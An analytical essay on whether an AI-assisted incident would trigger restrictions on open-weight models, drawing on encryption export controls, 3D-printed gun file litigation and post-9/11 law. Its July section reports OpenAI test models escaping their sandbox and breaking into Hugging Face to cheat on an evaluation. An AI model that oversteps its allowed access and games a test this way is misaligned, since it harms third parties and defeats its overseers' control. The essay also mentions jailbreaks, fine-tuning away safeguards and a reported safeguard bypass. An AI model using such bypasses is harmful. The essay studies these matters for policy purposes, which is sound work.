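# Historical analogies for a crackdown on open-weight AI models after an incident

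## What the analogies are meant to show, and the 2026 dispute over open models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI release many of the strongest open-weight models. The weights of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers run by its developer or a cloud partner, and customers use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

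The developer of a closed model can switch it off, ban a user or tighten a filter, but none of this is possible after an open release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can recall published weights, and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (a further round of training) or by jailbreaking (prompts that trick the model into complying). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter defending open weights, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. However, the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), so having a copy of the weights is not enough to make use of them.

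People who argue over what governments would do about open-weight models after an AI-assisted attack tend to reason from history, and four precedents recur: the US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, the litigation over Defense Distributed's files for 3D-printed guns, the security laws passed after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and the 2014 US pause on gain-of-function research (here, experiments likely to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful).

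### Two claims and five questions

The precedents are used to support two claims. The trigger claim is that a serious incident would lead governments to restrict open-weight models. The effectiveness claim is that such restrictions would keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. The same precedent can support the first claim and weaken the second. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after September 11, which is good evidence that a shock can produce restrictions quickly. But in 2014 a federal privacy board found no case in which bulk collection of phone records, the best-known programme under that law, had changed the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States.

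"Crackdown" is an elastic word too. The possible measures run from mild to severe:

1. **Procurement exclusion.** Government agencies stop buying or using certain models. Everyone else carries on.
2. **Limits on hosting or use.** Private companies may not offer the files for download, or may not run the model. Lawfare mentioned one version in its coverage of the 2026 dispute, making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.
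3. **Export licensing.** A developer needs a government licence before foreign persons or countries may have the model.
4. **Licensing before release.** The government must approve a model, or may block it, before anyone publishes it.
5. **A ban on publication.**

The ranking is rough, because the same rule can burden open and closed models very differently. A company with a closed model can meet an export rule by checking who its customers are. Someone who posts weights on a public site offers them to the whole world, so a licence requirement comes close to a ban unless regulators exempt published material. A contributor to Just Security objects to export controls on open models, arguing that the identity checks would destroy open access and that the controls would still do little about misuse at home. Export licensing can thus become a publication control, which restricts making files public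 rather than using them or making physical goods.

Five questions make the precedents comparable with one another and with model weights:

1. What set the restriction off: an attack, an accident, a publication, or a slower political worry?
2. Which lever did the government use? Restrictions bite hardest at a chokepoint, a step that few actors control, such as chips, large training runs, hosting sites or research grants.
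3. How many suppliers were there, and in which countries?
4. Could anyone withdraw the copies already in circulation?
5. How long did the restriction last?

### The June directive

The first US restriction of 2026 on access to particular models applied to closed ones. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

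According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process under a statute. By July 1 the government had lifted the controls. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found the bypass. Fable 5 was to return gradually, while Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for US organisations.

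A report of a weakness prompted the directive, and Anthropic, an interested party, knew of no harm from it. Officials used an export licence to impose the restriction, which lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic was the only supplier, it was in the United States, and its customers held no copies of the weights, so it could comply the same day. The case mildly supports the trigger claim, because officials acted fast and on much less than an attack. But Anthropic could carry out the order by itself, and it could not have cut off access if the weights had been public.

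### July: a break-in by closed models, a fight over open ones

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased system, with their safeguards turned off. The models broke out of the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. They then broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of open models, to cheat on the test. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unseen exploit and that OpenAI's staff did not know about it for several days.

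Hugging Face's defenders first turned to closed frontier models for help with the investigation, but the work required submitting real attack commands, and the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own hardware. Hugging Face says the model worked through more than 17,000 logged events and rebuilt the timeline in hours, a job that would usually take days (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

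Meanwhile Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, which came third on one independent index of model ability, and promised to publish its weights on July 27. On July 20 Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on top Chinese models. A few days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, or training its model on the outputs of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the options included sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that US firms may not supply without a licence.

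Companies answered on July 24 with the open letter. Its signatories, eventually more than 230, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models are single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". OpenAI and Google signed after publication. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only frontier lab to decline.

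Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on Anthropic's website on July 27. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Amodei thought capable open models may carry more risk than closed ones, since nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them, but argued that forbidding US businesses to use them would not help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is a strong argument, on grounds of effectiveness, against limits on commercial use. Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei considered it unproven that broad access favours defenders, as claimed in the letter, especially in biology, where an attacker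 might need only common materials and a defence could take years.

Critics read the same conduct as self-interest. PPC Land reported the accusation that Anthropic favoured a ban to protect its commercial position, since cheap open models undercut its products. An earlier complaint was that the company's talk had frightened Washington. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* count in which about five of every 1,000 words that Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. The count does not measure whether officials acted because of those statements. Uren also reports an anonymous source's claim that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every few months, but the source does not name Anthropic.

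Amodei's denial and the critics' suspicion are more compatible than either side acknowledged. Mandatory testing is not a ban, but if a failed test could stop a release, it would be licensing before release. That would restrict open models more, because their developers, unlike closed developers, cannot fix a fault in copies that others have already downloaded.

So closed models caused the incident, but open models became the target. A move against Chinese open models would probably have come without any hack. Kratsios's public complaint was about the theft of American technology, and Tech Policy Press likewise described the threatened controls as retaliation for distillation. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debut of Kimi K3 prompted the industry's push. Perrigo's account leans towards the trigger claim, though with the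 wrong culprit blamed, and presents the companies' campaign as an effort to head off a crackdown caused by alarm about cyberattacks. The Kimi K3 launch and the news of the hack came too close together to separate their effects cleanly.

The July break-in is therefore weak support for the trigger claim, but it doesn't refute it. It was a company's own test gone wrong, and the victim's use of GLM-5.2 gave opponents of restrictions their best example. An attack in which an open-weight model did serious damage would test the claim much better, and the means for one may already exist. Uren cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. If that gap has held, downloadable models would gain abilities like those of OpenAI's models in July between November 2026 and February 2027.

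### Restrictions in force and pending in December 2026

The first formal US policy after the hack exempted American open models. It was a framework for testing powerful models before release, which the White House settled on in early August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the framework asks only makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them, and that submission is voluntary. Submission may be less voluntary in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system. The government had not released the text by mid-October, so it was unclear which models the framework covers.

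No federal rule appears to have restricted the publication or commercial use of open weights as of early December. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the threatened Entity List designations had not happened, and there has been no sign of them since. An export rule did take effect on November 19, but it concerns hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that data centres that use advanced chips now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule could slow the training of future Chinese models, including open ones, but it does not affect weights that are already public.

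Congress was considering several proposals, most of them relatively mild. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", which include Chinese developers, and from acquiring software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department, naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others. It also covers "derivative models", meaning models fine-tuned, distilled or merged from a listed one, in an attempt to address the fact that anyone can modify and rename open weights.

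A draft under negotiation in the Senate went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to stop unsafe models. If the draft covered open weights, this would amount to licensing before release. Another bill would instead promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). Any of these bills that the current Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

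Chinese companies supply most of the leading open models, and the Chinese government was considering limits too. In July it discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Webster argued in August that the government could certainly stop its companies from releasing weights but had not decided to. In a speech that summer, Xi Jinping had called for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster thought that a revolt by dissidents using open models was an unlikely reason for a clampdown, because the state watches its internet so closely, and that a cyber threat to Chinese interests was a more plausible one.

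On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry cites the danger that attackers will use AI to write malicious code as one reason, but points to no particular incident. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that a first release of new weights containing a listed technology might need permission while older releases stay exempt. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the announcement. Consultation closed on November 15, and no final catalogue seems to have followed by early December. EconoTimes'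 *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.3 online while the draft was pending.

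## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

China's draft catalogue exempts technology that is already public. US export rules have a similar exemption, but the government extended it to encryption only after a fight that lasted most of the 1990s. Opponents of restrictions on open weights often cite that fight as proof that export licensing cannot stop software from spreading.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades it was mainly a tool of armies and spies, and the State Department kept it on the Munitions List, which covers military items that cannot be exported without a licence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to remain able to read them, and no attack had prompted the controls.

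### From munition to retail product

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave home computer users encryption no government was known to be able to break. He rushed the release because a Senate bill urged providers of communications services and equipment to keep messages readable to the authorities. Copies spread abroad within days. In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether the release amounted to exporting a munition without a licence, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which was legal to ship abroad. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

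In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption for telephone calls, using an 80-bit key, but let investigators decrypt them. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and give the halves to investigators who had legal authority. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the escrow. Few people outside the government bought the chip, and the administration began promoting key escrow in software instead.

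Export licensing depended on key length. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Under a 1992 deal with the software industry, companies could export mass-market products with 40-bit keys after a quick review. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Netscape's American customers could use 128-bit keys, which would take 2^88 times as much work to search.

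In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose export rules cover civilian goods with possible military uses. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products that year. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a one-time review, and let anyone post encryption source code online after notifying the government.

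### Why the government gave way

The usual explanation is that strong encryption was also available from abroad. In a June 1999 survey, Lance Hoffman's team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. At least 167 used strong ciphers, and the team judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. An American company that could not get an export licence therefore lost the sale to a foreign competitor, and the buyer got strong encryption anyway.

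But foreign supply can't fully explain why the government relaxed the controls, because it was already large when the government was still defending them. The same team had counted 656 foreign products in December 1997, and Clinton had ordered officials in 1996 not to treat foreign availability as a reason to relax the rules. By 1999 the politics had changed. Online commerce was booming, software companies had organised, and more than half the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel also ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had challenged the licensing of source code on free-speech grounds, although the court later withdrew the opinion.

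The US government had also tried to cut off the supply of encryption from abroad. In December 1998 it persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to restrict mass-market encryption above 64 bits. The agreement exempted public-domain software, and members applied it unevenly. Nine months later the White House announced the liberalisation and a request for $80 million to help the FBI access encrypted evidence by other technical means.

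Commercial pressure seems to have been the decisive factor. Companies' best argument was that foreign suppliers also offered encryption, and the litigation was an added risk for the government. If so, the July 2026 letter from more than 230 companies matters at least as much to the fate of open weights as how easily files can be copied.

### The argument from encryption to weights

The argument is that, for three reasons, export controls on open weights will fail as those on encryption did. Weights are files that people can copy at almost no cost. Foreign developers supply them too, so a US restriction does not remove the capability from the world. Attackers will ignore the restriction, so it will constrain only law-abiding users.

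Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe the failure of the encryption controls as a lesson about software that anyone can copy and share, and think open-weight models raise the same problem in a new form. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that weights are more like encryption than centrifuges, so governments should regulate hardware instead. Coin Center, a group that defends cryptocurrency, uses the Clipper chip in *America Should Out-Open China* to argue that restrictions hinder defenders more than attackers, because criminals and hostile states were never going to choose encryption the government could read. It sees the same mistake in the closed models that refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in. Coin Center concedes that open tools will empower criminals, but it wants governments to punish the crimes rather than restrict the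 tools.

The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reaches a similar conclusion without drawing on the history. Its main evidence concerns Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic offered to only a small group of organisations in April 2026. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software with older open-weight models. But they searched code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than choosing where to look.

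Model weights can be copied, but the largest models need costly hardware, whereas PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Most businesses would get such a model from a repository or rent a cloud company's servers, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that a US ban can reach both. A ban would not stop someone with their own servers or an offshore host, and it would matter less for small models because, as Gomes notes, free tools already run compressed versions on ordinary computers.

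**Foreign supply.** Developers outside the United States publish strong models, but these are not perfect substitutes for the best closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint test of Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes in July 2026. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models averaged about 20 such successes. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from those models. An attacker who can keep trying could still use a model that succeeds one time in ten.

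The foreign supply of open-weight models is also more concentrated than the supply of encryption products was in 1999, when 35 countries made them and no single foreign government could have stopped production. The Chinese government could halt new releases of most of the leading open-weight models, and the copies already in circulation would gradually fall behind. The foreign-supply argument is strong today, but it depends on the Chinese government continuing to allow these releases.

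*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a formal model to show when restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. It assumes that a group denied an AI model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), which is also the share of the AI model's usefulness that an open release would add for that group.

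Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, an open release adds 39% of that usefulness for the attackers after one year and 50% for the defenders. On those numbers the critics are right, because a restriction holds defenders back more than these attackers. But an opportunist with no other route to the capability gains nearly 100% from an open release. A restriction can therefore prevent a good deal of crime even if it does little to stop foreign intelligence services.

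Permanent controlled access came out best in 18% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Its share rose from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse was mildest to 38% where it was most severe. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they show that the severity of opportunistic misuse is the key question. The encryption precedent is more persuasive when the feared user is a capable state than when it is an amateur.

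### Where the comparison is weakest

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals can use it to hide, but it cannot break into a hospital's computers or help someone plan the production of a virus. When strong encryption spread, the NSA and the police lost information they could once collect. An open model with strong hacking skills, by contrast, can give an attacker a new ability. Open weights also protect their users. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein describes dissidents who run models on their own machines so that no company or government can read their questions. Still, a government that tolerated widespread encryption could consistently restrict a model that could do serious harm.

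Frontier AI models also take far more resources to make than encryption software did. A good student could write a cipher from a textbook, and in 1995 programmers were printing a few lines of working encryption code on T-shirts. A frontier model needs a huge training run on scarce chips. Gomes cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China about 15%. Governments can regulate chips and data centres, but the encryption controls had no such chokepoint.

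US chip controls have at most slowed Chinese developers, who trained the best open models despite them. Smugglers also evade the controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Gomes. Restricting the chips used for training may still be the best option available, because a smuggler has to move a chip physically, whereas PGP crossed borders as soon as somebody posted it online.

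### Did the controls fail?

The export controls of the 1990s were fairly effective for several years at keeping most of the world's ordinary messages readable, though they could not keep strong encryption from a determined adversary once PGP was out. American companies disliked maintaining both a strong version of a product and a weak one for export, so many sold the weak one everywhere. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the export rules had held back strong encryption in the United States as well as abroad.

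The export controls seem likely to have delayed encryption in mass-market products by a few years, though nobody can say exactly how long. Encryption kept spreading slowly after the controls ended, and Firefox users loaded half of their web pages over encrypted connections only in early 2017. Cost, inconvenience and indifference must explain much of that slow adoption. A supporter of controls on open weights could still fairly say that a delay of a few years would be worthwhile. That would be a long time in AI, where open models have trailed closed ones by months.

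The controls also weakened web security in a way that nobody noticed until 2015. To comply with them, developers in the 1990s had included deliberately weak "export-grade" settings in web software, and much web software still accepted those settings in 2015. That March, researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker sitting between a browser and a website make them use a 512-bit RSA key, the old export limit. About 37% of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable at first. Breaking one such key took seven or eight hours and about $100 of rented computing.

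Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. It initially affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers shared the same 512-bit number, an attacker could do a week of calculations in advance and then break individual connections in about a minute. Both flaws came from rules that had been lifted 15 years earlier. No major attack through either one is publicly known.

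This part of the history is a poor analogy for restricting open weights, because a government that refuses to license a model does not leave a weakened component in other people's software. A closer parallel would be a rule that allowed only deliberately weakened models to circulate, which defenders might then build into their tools.

### Two attacks that brought no encryption law

No incident set off the encryption controls, so their origin provides little evidence about whether an incident would trigger a crackdown. Two later attacks are better tests. Two days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, Senator Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, called for makers of encryption products to give the government a way to read messages. By mid-October, his office said he would not introduce a bill. Congress passed the Patriot Act that month without any such requirement.

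In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of them had used. It obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock the phone, then dropped the case in March 2016 after buying another way to get into it. In April Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein published a draft bill that would have required companies to hand over readable data, or help to obtain it, when a court ordered them to. The White House declined to back the draft, technology companies criticized it strongly, and the senators never formally introduced it.

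These cases are evidence against a simple version of the trigger claim, that a bad enough attack is sufficient to cause a crackdown. In both, the affected companies were large and American, and banks and shops already depended on the technology. Security specialists also widely agreed that criminals could use any access built for the police. In 2016, the FBI's purchase also removed the urgency. Open-weight models have powerful corporate supporters, but fewer people depend on them and many of the best come from China, a strategic rival, so a restriction on Chinese models would be much easier to pass than a rule that weakened every American phone.

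The pattern may also be limited to the United States. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers order companies to remove some kinds of encryption, and Apple withdrew its strongest protection for cloud backups from British users in 2025 after reportedly receiving such an order. Australia passed a law in December 2018 that can compel companies to help investigators access encrypted messages, although it bars demands that would create a "systemic weakness".

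### The exemption for published software and weights

The Commerce Department's export rules generally do not apply to "published" software and technology, which anyone may obtain and share freely. Clinton's 1996 order denied this exemption to encryption software but kept it for printed books of code. The 2000 reform restored most of the exemption for published encryption source code, provided that whoever posted the code told the government where it was. Since 2021, this notice has been required only for non-standard cryptography.

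Open weights benefited from the same approach. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which for the first time required export licences for model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than the most heavily trained open one. Releasing an open model trained with enough computing would therefore have freed some closed models from control.

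Explanations of the exemption for open weights differ. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason that nobody can contain weights after publication. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* cites the political backlash against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that covered open models and that the governor vetoed in 2024. All three reasons may have played a part, but only the practical one would still hold unchanged after a serious incident.

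The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. That August, Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Less than a year later, the administration was considering measures against Chinese open-weight models.

The exemption is a policy choice, and the 1996 order is a precedent for withdrawing it from one kind of software. Officials have also stretched the rules, as when the June 2026 directive treated access to a hosted model as an export, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel. A licence requirement for publishing new American weights is therefore legally conceivable, though it would face the free-speech objection that Bernstein raised.

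The practical effect of export controls on open-weight models would depend on timing. Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Before a model's weights are published, a government can deal with a known company that holds the only copies. Chips are another possible chokepoint. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule on data centres serving Chinese companies also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. According to an August 2026 article in Just Security, such controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed where open releases have already spread the technology around the world.

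## 3D-printed gun files and whether model weights are speech

In 2013, the State Department used the export law that once covered encryption to order the files for a 3D-printed gun off the internet. Lawsuits over that order and its successors are still going, and in February 2026 they led to an appeals court ruling on when a computer file counts as speech. A court would have to decide the same question if the US government required a licence to publish model weights.

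### From the Liberator to New Jersey's law

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could 3D-print without a serial number. Wilson said he wanted to make the state's ability to regulate firearms technologically irrelevant, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article from the University of Richmond's law and technology journal. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. Within days of the release, the State Department ordered Wilson to remove them on the ground that they were technical data subject to export controls. Wilson complied, but file-sharing sites already had copies.

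Publication of the Liberator files alone prompted the order, since nobody had been shot with the gun. The State Department needed no new law. It could treat posting the files as an export because foreigners could access a public website.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the department in 2015. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New Orleans gave more weight to national security than to the company's interest in publishing, and left the restriction in place while the case went on. Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules* correctly reported that the restriction would stay but misstated the reason, since the judges declined to decide whether the files were speech.

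In the summer of 2018, under a new administration, the State Department settled with the company, letting it post the files and paying nearly $40,000 towards its legal costs. A group of states sued at once, and on July 31 a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, halted the release. In November 2019 Lasnik ruled that the department had acted unlawfully because it had not properly explained why it no longer considered the files a danger.

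In January 2020 the government tried another approach by moving most civilian firearms, with their technical data, from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce generally exempts published material, so it wrote an exception to keep the gun files under control. A file for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that US law treats as the gun), still needs a licence if someone posts it online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Another federal judge in Seattle, Richard Jones, blocked the transfer of the files in March 2020, but an appeals court overruled him in April 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

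The Commerce exception is probably the closest existing precedent for a US publication control on open weights. It keeps the general exemption for published software but excludes one kind of file, defined by what the file does. Officials could draft a similar exception for weights above some capability threshold.

Separately, New Jersey's attorney general threatened in July 2018 to sue Defense Distributed under the state's public nuisance and negligence laws. The company took the files down and began mailing them to customers on USB drives and SD cards. That November the state made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed's challenge to that law is now the relevant case for AI.

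### When courts treat code as speech

A court that hears a free-speech challenge first asks whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it does, the court decides how strong a justification the government needs for the restriction. Under strict scrutiny, a rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass, since it requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a burden on speech no greater than necessary. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require permission before publication.

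Three appeals cases from around 2000 led to the slogan "code is speech". *Bernstein* (1999) concerned the encryption controls. Two of the three judges held that source code, the human-readable version of a program, was expressive as cryptographers used it, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it. In *Junger* (2000), another challenge to the encryption rules, a different court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid. *Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program could be speech between programmers but upheld the ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

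None of the three cases left a binding judgment that struck down a restriction on publishing software, and the opinions contain little that would help with weights. The *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version of a program, because it had no evidence of anyone using it expressively. The decision is sometimes misread as excluding object code, including in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025).

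On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against Defense Distributed. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Under the ruling, anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use communicates something. Courts should consider the code's technical nature, purpose and content, how people use it, and who is communicating with whom.

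Krause rejected the argument that code is speech merely because someone could learn from it. Using an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, Krause wrote that robbing a bank can teach others how to do it, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob one. Krause added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint was not specific enough. The company listed file types and asserted that each file had technical, artistic and political value, but did not explain which files the New Jersey law restricted or what they expressed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add detail, and it declined.

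The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech. It also left open how strictly a court should examine New Jersey's law if they are, whether the law is a prior restraint or discriminates by content, whether it restricts too much lawful speech, and whether the state's reasons are good enough. It did reject the argument that the law is too vague.

Both sides have described the result too favorably to themselves. Everytown Law, which litigates for gun control, announced that the court had found "no constitutional barrier" to regulating the files, but the judges stopped before testing the law against the First Amendment. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blames "legal technicalities", but the requirement to prove expressive use is a substantive rule that will make future cases harder.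 Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) is more accurate. It reports that technology companies gained a better chance of protection for their code, provided that judges find it expressive enough.

The ruling binds federal courts only in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. A federal judge in Florida nevertheless adopted its new test within two weeks, according to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed with the Supreme Court on August 10. The petition argues that the Third Circuit has split from *Junger*, under which a program's function matters only at the second stage, when a court weighs the restriction. It also raises a dispute over whether the case belongs in Texas, so the Court could take the case without saying much about code.

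New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court's docket for No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that the Court requested a response on September 24 and that the state filed its opposition on November 25. The request suggests that at least one justice was interested, though the Court turns down most petitions even after requesting a response. By early December, it had not decided whether to hear the case.

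### Are weights speech?

The best-known argument that model weights are not speech comes from Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Programmers write source code partly for each other, but model weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read. People share them so that a computer can run the model. Rozenshtein accepts that code lies on a spectrum between speech and function, and puts weights well towards the functional end. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat distributing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

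Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model to express themselves, just as the government could not justify banning a video game on the grounds that nobody reads its object code. And if someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, the restriction would have to pass intermediate scrutiny. In 2024, Rozenshtein considered the first exception minor because most people used closed models or accessed models through the cloud. It would matter more if a ban also covered American companies hosting open models, because their customers would lose access as well.

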